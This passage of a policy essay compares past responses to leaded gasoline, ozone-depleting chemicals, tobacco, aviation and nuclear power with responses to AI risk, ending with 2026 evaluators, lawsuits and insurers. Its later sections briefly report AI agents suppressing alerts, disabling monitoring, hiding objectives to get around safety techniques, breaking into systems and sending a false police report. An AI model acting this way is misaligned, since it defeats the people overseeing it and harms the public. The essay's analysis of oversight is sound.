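The dates below depend on what counts as a warning and what counts as action. For fossil fuels, they run from a 1979 National Academy of Sciences report to 2005, when the Kyoto Protocol became binding on some rich countries.

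| | Leaded gasoline (US) | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Tobacco (US) | Fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years from warning to binding action | 48 (1925–1973), or 8 from Patterson's 1965 paper | 13 (1974–1987), or 4 to the US ban on sprays | 16 to warning labels (1950–1966), 48 to the 1998 settlement | 26 (1979–2005), with no binding global limit yet |
| Cost of substitutes | Low | High per kilogram, low per refrigerator | High for addicted smokers | High until the 2010s, now low for much electricity but not for flying |
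| Industries with an opposing interest | Carmakers, later large refiners | Makers of substitutes, including DuPont | Few and weak | Wind, solar and battery companies |
| Visibility of the harm | Low without blood tests | High from 1985 | Clear in statistics, hidden in any one smoker | Low at first, now rising |
| Who bears it | Mainly children | Everyone | Mainly smokers | Mainly poorer countries and later generations |

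Societies may act quickly when substitutes are cheap and a powerful industry gains from the change, but with only four cases, this pattern could be due to chance. Suppose we label each case quick or slow, then toss a coin to decide each of five yes-or-no features for every case. The chance that at least one feature perfectly separates the quick cases from the slow ones is about 49%.

The cases aren't independent either, since the same American agency regulated lead and CFCs under powers that Congress granted in the same decade. The row on substitutes is also much easier to fill in with hindsight. In 1970, an official who trusted the oil industry would have entered its estimate of $4.2 billion under lead.

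In the lead, ozone and tobacco cases, the companies that depended most on the product did not drop their denials first and then accept limits. Ethyl kept fighting, the large cigarette makers conceded after they had lost, and DuPont changed its view once it had something else to sell. If AI follows the same pattern, we should expect the companies with the most at stake to be convinced last, and limits to come from people who depend on AI less or in a different way.

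### Is there an unleaded AI?

Unleaded gasoline was a good substitute for leaded because cars still ran on it. AI with stronger safeguards would likewise be a good substitute if it did the same work for slightly more money. OpenAI expects its new monitoring to need 20% more computing. If the same increase applied to customers' use of AI, and computing made up half the price, the price would rise by about 10%, which many businesses would pay.

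It is hard to know whether AI safeguards work. Chemists could measure how much chlorine a new coolant would release before anyone sold it, but nobody can yet test whether a safeguard will contain a system much more capable than today's. Smokers switched to filter cigarettes in the 1950s because they seemed safer, but switching did little for their health. An AI safeguard could likewise reassure people without removing the danger, and the developers selling it would have a strong incentive to believe it worked.

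Only some people could accept slower AI development as a substitute for faster development. An accountant who relies on a current model loses nothing she already has if the next one arrives a year late. The same is true of most people whose dependence on AI is operational, although someone waiting for a cure that AI might find would lose a lot. A slowdown would only hurt shareholders, who have paid for growth that hasn't happened yet, and chipmakers, who need new orders every year. It should therefore meet much less resistance from the public than from investors, unless workers also come to rely on promised improvements.

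An industry ally like General Motors is harder to find for AI regulation, because no large industry sells a product that unsafe AI ruins the way lead ruined catalytic converters. The nearest parallel may be with the large refiners of 1982. A developer that has already spent a billion dollars on monitoring gains from a rule that makes its rivals do the same, because it is at a disadvantage until they do.

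The expectation of binding limits influenced DuPont more than anything else, but that expectation is weak in the United States at the end of 2026. The president has ruled out a slowdown, and the accord that six companies signed in September includes no penalties. Lawsuits against AI companies could change what those companies expect, as the states' lawsuits did for tobacco companies.

### When the makers would die too

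Cigarette executives didn't have to smoke, and Ethyl's directors could raise their children far from busy roads. But an AI catastrophe might kill the people who caused it, along with their families. That risk should make them more careful than the leaders of any of the earlier industries.

AI developers' own deaths would be a tiny part of the harm from a catastrophe they caused. Schwartz and colleagues called leaded gasoline a classic externality because each driver bore almost none of the damage from his own exhaust. A developer who causes human extinction bears one death in about eight billion. Someone who would accept a 1% chance of dying for a great achievement, as early astronauts did, may value their own life highly and still impose a risk on others that most of them would refuse.

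Sharing the danger could also make denial more likely. A cigarette executive who didn't smoke could read his own scientists' reports without fearing for himself, which made it easier to know the truth and lie about it. An AI executive who reads that the technology may kill her children has a strong reason not to believe it. If dread affects belief as the economists' models suggest, AI companies should have fewer people who lie about the danger than the tobacco industry did, and more who are sincerely mistaken about it.

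The precedents offer slight evidence that shared danger isn't enough to make people careful. DuPont's managers depended on the same ozone layer as everyone else and opposed limits for 12 years, and Thomas Midgley kept promoting tetraethyl lead after it had poisoned him. But the danger to DuPont's managers was a somewhat higher risk of skin cancer decades later, which is far less serious than extinction.

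### When there may be no second try

People had time to correct their mistakes with each of the earlier dangers. Doctors counted deaths from lung cancer, the EPA saw lead levels fall in children's blood, and scientists tracked the ozone hole by satellite from year to year. If the first AI catastrophe is one people can't recover from, nobody will be able to use it as evidence, sue over it or write a better law afterwards.

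However, governments did not always wait for the harm. The EPA limited lead before Needleman's study, and countries agreed to the Montreal Protocol before anyone had proved that CFCs caused the ozone hole. In both cases, officials acted on a warning sign and a plausible mechanism. There is more reason to act early when a mistake would be permanent, and people who would risk a recoverable loss may refuse to risk a permanent one.

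Like the ozone hole, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was sudden, did little lasting damage, and alarmed people who had ignored years of theoretical warnings. But anyone with the right instruments could measure the hole again every spring, while a developer can fix the fault behind an incident within weeks. The fix may remove the most visible sign of the deeper problem without solving it.

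Surviving such incidents can also reassure people more than it should. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI carries a 5% yearly chance of catastrophe and that it carries none. After five years without a catastrophe, they should lower the probability of the dangerous case from 50% to about 44%. If AI is growing more capable, the early years are even weaker evidence about the later ones. An investor who wants to believe AI is safe could easily treat those five years as proof.

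## Why larger stakes can draw more scrutiny

An investor who wants to believe AI is safe faces people who would gain from proving him wrong. The bank that lends to his company, the insurer that covers it and the rival that wants its customers all have a reason to look for faults he would rather not see. The scrutiny view holds that a growing industry attracts more of these people and that they look harder for faults.

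An inspection is worth paying for if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. Suppose a $1 million inspection lowers the chance of loss by one percentage point. A lender with $10 million at stake would save only $100,000 on average and wouldn't pay for it, but a lender with $1 billion at stake would save $10 million, so it would pay for the inspection.

### Forecasts that leave out the reaction

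People who forecast disaster often underestimate how much others will do to avoid a harm they can see coming. Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, calls this sleepwalk bias. One of his examples is Karl Marx, who expected the ruling classes to do nothing to prevent a revolution.

Schubert suggests two causes. The first is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. The second is that forecasters blur predictions with warnings. Someone who predicts a disaster may only mean that it will happen if nobody acts. Leaving out that condition gets the forecast more attention, which can help prevent the disaster.

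He also mentions Y2K, a flaw that made many older computer programs misread the year 2000 as 1900. Because they depended so heavily on computers, companies and governments spent about $300 billion fixing it before any disaster happened. This is one of the best cases for the scrutiny view. However, countries that prepared much less, such as Italy, also had little trouble, so the danger may never have been very large.

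The discounting view could itself be an example of sleepwalk bias, since it predicts that people who depend on AI won't react to its dangers. Readers of Schubert's essay objected that people did sleepwalk into some disasters, such as the First World War and the 2008 financial crisis. He replied that his claim was about the average forecast. Nobody has a representative sample of past warnings to test that claim on, and a list of famous warnings would have the same flaw as the histories of tobacco and lead.

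Schubert thinks people are more likely to sleepwalk into a disaster if it arrives too fast, they can't tell whether it will happen, other concerns seem more pressing, they are in conflict or wait for each other to act, or the problem is technically harder than they first thought. AI meets all of these conditions to some degree. Amodei fears that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within a year, experts dispute what the near misses mean, voters rank the issue low, and developers and governments worry about losing ground to rivals. Nobody yet knows how to test a safeguard on a system much more capable than today's. So although sleepwalk bias is a reason to distrust gloomy forecasts in general, AI may be an exception.

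In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Matthew Barnett (2023) applied the argument to AI, objecting to stories of catastrophe that assume an "inattentive humanity". In one, by Marius Hobbhahn, somebody uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert had replied that people understand oil spills, whereas harm from a new technology that grows more powerful every year would make them fear worse to come. Barnett expected governments to regulate AI more strictly as it became more capable. He gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt rules with sensible tests for deceptive AI before 2035.

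Events have partly supported them. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, and people reacted to it much as Schubert had predicted. But President Biden's executive order on AI, Barnett's main evidence, lasted less than fifteen months before Trump revoked it. Barnett also pointed out that the attention AI received in 2023 came while its economic effects were still tiny. This is a difficulty for the scrutiny view, because people were reacting to what the models could do when few had much money at stake.

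### Who does the looking

As an industry grows, more people lose if it fails. When only a few enthusiasts flew, a crash hurt mainly the pilot. Today a grounded airliner costs the airline, its lenders, airports and hotels money, so they all have a reason to ask what went wrong. A hospital that relies on an AI system has a similar reason to ask about the system's failures. But people can often protect themselves without making the technology safer. An investor who discovers that a developer's safeguards don't work can sell their shares without telling anyone about the problem.

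Insurers and lenders charge more when the risk is greater. If a bank wants $1 billion of cover against an AI failure that has a 1% chance of happening each year, an insurer has to charge more than $10 million a year. A safeguard that halves the chance saves the bank about $5 million a year, so the bank has a reason to buy it even if its managers think the danger is imaginary. This can't work for extinction. Nobody would be left to make a claim, so an insurer who thought extinction likely would have no reason to raise the premium.

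Large companies are also worth suing. Few lawyers would take a $1 billion case against a start-up that has $1 million, but a big developer can pay. The threat of a lawsuit weakens when the damage exceeds what the company is worth. A developer worth $1 trillion that takes a 1% chance of doing $50 trillion of damage imposes an expected loss of $500 billion on other people, but it can expect to pay at most $10 billion because it can't pay more than it is worth.

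Rivals can win customers by exposing each other's faults, and they win more in a bigger market. But bad publicity about one product can frighten customers away from competing products too, which gave cigarette makers a reason to stop competing on health.

Voters start to notice a technology once it enters their lives. Politicians could ignore AI more easily in 2018 than they can now that their constituents use it to edit letters and face proposals for data centers nearby. But voters mostly notice what has already happened to them, not the risk of a future catastrophe.

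### Airliners and reactors

Airlines lose more from an accident than most industries do, and they are inspected more closely. In 2024, Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra estimated that the worldwide risk of a passenger dying on a flight fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Air travel grew enormously over that period, so safety improved as the stakes rose.

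This is partly because the industry makes it easy to report bad news. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence, and the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for honest mistakes. The investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board don't regulate or promote airlines, so they have no earlier decisions of their own to defend.

Much of this scrutiny followed crashes, though. Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people. Crashes also happened regularly, and the industry could survive them and learn from the investigations. The same may not be true of AI catastrophes.

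In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, which affected American nuclear power much as the Grand Canyon collision had affected aviation. Power companies realized that one badly run plant could turn the public against all of them. By the end of the year they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors grade every plant, and the companies' mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. The political scientist Joseph Rees called the companies "hostages of each other". In this case economic dependence led to closer inspection, because each company's income depended on how well the others ran even their worst plants.

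Insurers had been less helpful with the worst case. In the 1950s they would cover only $60 million per reactor, far less than a large accident could cost. Congress responded in 1957 by capping the industry's liability for an accident at $560 million, most of which the government would pay, and the companies then built the reactors.

In Japan, which got nearly 30% of its electricity from reactors, dependence seems to have weakened scrutiny. In 2008 engineers at Tokyo Electric Power calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 meters could hit the Fukushima plant. The company had prepared for less than half that height. Managers asked for more study and did not build a higher wall. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. After the meltdowns of 2011, a parliamentary commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company.

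Coal gives another reason to doubt that an industry's economic importance leads to stricter inspection. In 1979 it supplied nearly half of American electricity, while nuclear power supplied about a tenth. Coal also killed far more people per unit of electricity, mostly through air pollution, yet reactors faced much stricter inspection. This seems to have been because people feared a sudden disaster more than a steady loss of life.

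### The 737 MAX

Boeing had an enormous stake in building planes that didn't crash, but it still built one that did. In 2011 it was losing orders to a more efficient Airbus, so it decided to put bigger engines on its old 737 instead of designing a new plane. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down based on a reading from a single sensor.

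According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if its pilots needed simulator training. Boeing therefore had a strong reason to treat MCAS as a minor change. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and 39% of those who answered a 2016 internal survey reported undue pressure.

In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading on a Lion Air flight set off MCAS, software that pushes down the nose of Boeing's 737 MAX, and all 189 people on board died. FAA staff then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, a second crash, in Ethiopia, killed 157 people. China grounded the plane the next day, and the United States followed two days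 later. The crashes and the grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion.

Who did the checking mattered more than the size of Boeing's stake. The company's inspectors worked for managers who would lose money right away from a delay. A crash would cost those managers far more, but it was uncertain and would come later. Foreign regulators, who had less reason to protect Boeing, were the first to ground the plane, but only after a second crash.

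### How much risk a rational society would accept

In *The AI Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024) worked out when a society that judges AI's dangers correctly should accept a chance of extinction in exchange for faster growth. The figures here come from the working paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023).

In the simpler of his two models, AI makes consumption grow by *g* a year, but each year of using it carries a chance *h* that everyone dies. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Society should keep using AI as long as

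*h* × *v* < *g*

The left-hand side is the expected loss from another year of AI, and the right-hand side is the gain. A year of an American's life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is roughly 6. Jones sets *g* at 10% and *h* at 1%, values he says he made up. The expected loss is then 1% × 6, or 6%, which is less than the 10% gain, so society goes ahead. If *h* were 2%, the loss would be 12%, and society should never start.

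As people get richer, *v* rises, because life is better and each additional dollar matters less. With an *h* of 1%, society should stop when *v* reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption comes to add less satisfaction. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, while at 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

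If risk aversion is 2, Jones's formula becomes *v* = 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption relative to today's. Today *c* is 1, so *v* is 6. *v* reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, or 1.57. At 10% annual growth, this takes four and a half years, and the chance of extinction over that time is about 4%.

| Risk aversion | Consumption when society stops | Years of using AI | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
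| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

A rational society would become more cautious as AI made it richer, because it would have more to lose and less to gain from further growth. The discounting view predicts that people will instead become less cautious.

In the second model, society takes a single risk of extinction at the start in return for permanent benefits. With 10% growth and a risk aversion of 2, Jones found that society should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. Infinite consumption would raise this limit only to 7.1%, because extra consumption soon adds almost nothing to people's welfare. But if AI also halved death rates, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the limit would rise to 29%. The case for taking a large risk therefore depends much more on medicine than on growth, although finance ministers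 and shareholders depend on growth.

Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, so they should accept less risk than he calculates. He also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden's "The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk" adds that option, and its corrected results from August 2025 include cases in which society should pause first.

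### How much it would spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that developers will build advanced AI anyway. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. He points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

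In the main case of his March 2025 draft, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. He concludes that people who care only about themselves should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%.

This looks far too high on Jones's own assumptions. Ten years of such spending would cost each American about $134,000, but if a life is valued at $10 million, cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000. Jones seems to have counted the benefit of ten years' spending but the cost of only one year.

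If the cost of all ten years is included, his main case justifies no spending. But justified spending rises to roughly 8% of GDP a year if the risk is 5%, which is the lower of the median estimates in a survey of AI researchers that he cites. It rises to about 5% if the risk is 1% but people also care about one future generation as large as today's population.

How much to spend on reducing the risk depends heavily on how large the risk is, so motivated discounting could lead to severe underspending. Suppose the evidence supports a 5% risk, but people have persuaded themselves that it is 1%. A finance ministry that used their estimate and made no mistakes of its own would spend nothing when it should have spent 8% of GDP.

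Jones's models describe what a rational society would do, but no real society decides this way. Using them means assuming that society can decide collectively about AI, which *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* calls "a big if!" A developer that removed a 1% risk of extinction would benefit everyone on Earth but could charge almost none of them for it, so it has much less reason than society to remove the risk. Jones thinks the result without government action is almost certainly inefficient, and he asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

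### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

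These evaluators do examine loss of control, and unlike the people who checked the 737 MAX, they don't work for the company they are checking. But they lack the legal authority that bank examiners have. Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators in, and nothing in these terms lets an evaluator stop a release. The auditors that six companies have promised the White House will have no legal authority either.

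The evaluators' work may also get harder. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors in its share-sale prospectus that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its safety research. The company also said the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by hiding their objectives, so it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. Six outside evaluators would have the same difficulty.

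### Two lawsuits in one week

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he called the company a public nuisance and accused it of misleading people about its safety. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI answered that he was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found. The state began its investigation after the attack, which it now calls "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

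Some of Bonta's evidence came from OpenAI. In October the company had disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If prosecutors use such disclosures in safety lawsuits, companies may tell the public less. A judge could limit this effect by treating companies that conceal problems more harshly than those that disclose them.

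At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to children, dangerous medical advice and chatbots that encourage paranoia or suicide. So most of the state lawsuits are about harm to individual users.

Four days before Bonta, four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to bar AI systems from directing research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the July attack and then describes other incidents, including one in which an agent got into an Australian government health database and another in which a model sent a false report to the Philadelphia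 police. It also quotes the companies' executives, including Sam Altman, who said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world".

This suit is about extinction as well as cyberattacks, but economic stakes don't explain it well. The plaintiffs are campaigners, not customers or investors who stand to lose money. They asked for a court order rather than damages, so the companies' wealth didn't make them more attractive to sue.

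### Insurers step back

Insurers have a clear financial reason to examine AI's risks, but some have tried to avoid covering them. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers, including AIG, had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Anthropic told investors a year later that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that even without such an incident, the company's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement and insuring its directors is costing more.

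An insurer that refuses to cover a risk gives a useful warning, but it can no longer demand safeguards in return for cover. When insurers refused to cover the worst reactor accidents, Congress capped the industry's liability. A similar cap for AI would reduce what developers stand to lose from a catastrophe and so weaken their incentive to prevent one.

Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence that financial stakes can lead a company to disclose a catastrophic risk. Because it was selling shares, the company had to warn buyers of serious risks, and it wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the company also warned in the same document that delaying or restricting a model for more safety testing could hurt its competitive position.

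### Did money or incidents bring the scrutiny?

| Scrutiny | What seems to have set it off | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | The July attack and the calls to slow down | Mainly loss of control |
| California's suit | The July attack | Agents escaping control, with little lasting harm so far |
| The nonprofits' suit | The July attack and executives' warnings | Everything up to extinction |
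| Other states' suits | Harm to users | Everyday harms |
| Insurers' exclusions | Fear of large claims | Financial loss |
| Anthropic's prospectus | The sale of shares | Everything up to extinction |

The timing suggests that incidents mattered more than money. Spending on AI rose quickly in 2025 while the federal government was loosening its oversight. The evaluators and both California suits arrived within four months of the July attack. Insurers acted before the attack, but they were worried about claims they might have to pay, which can't include extinction. Only the prospectus connects money directly to catastrophic risk, and it discloses that risk without reducing it.

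However, an incident may have much effect only when people have a large stake in the technology involved. If a student's program had broken into Hugging Face, California would probably not have called the student a public nuisance. OpenAI's agents caused more alarm because hundreds of millions of people use the company's products and it was about to build more capable systems. On this account, people scrutinize a technology when it is important to them and has just failed in public, and much less when only one of these is true.

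A year without incidents would help show whether scrutiny depends more on the size of the stakes or on incidents. Suppose spending on AI keeps rising in 2027 and no AI agents break into anything. If larger stakes draw scrutiny, developers should give their evaluators more access, and insurers should start offering cover in return for inspections. If scrutiny depends on incidents, developers will let their agreements with evaluators lapse, and attorneys general will go back to suing over chatbots that harm children. Scrutiny would then be weak before a catastrophe that gave no warning, because such a catastrophe would follow a similarly quiet period.
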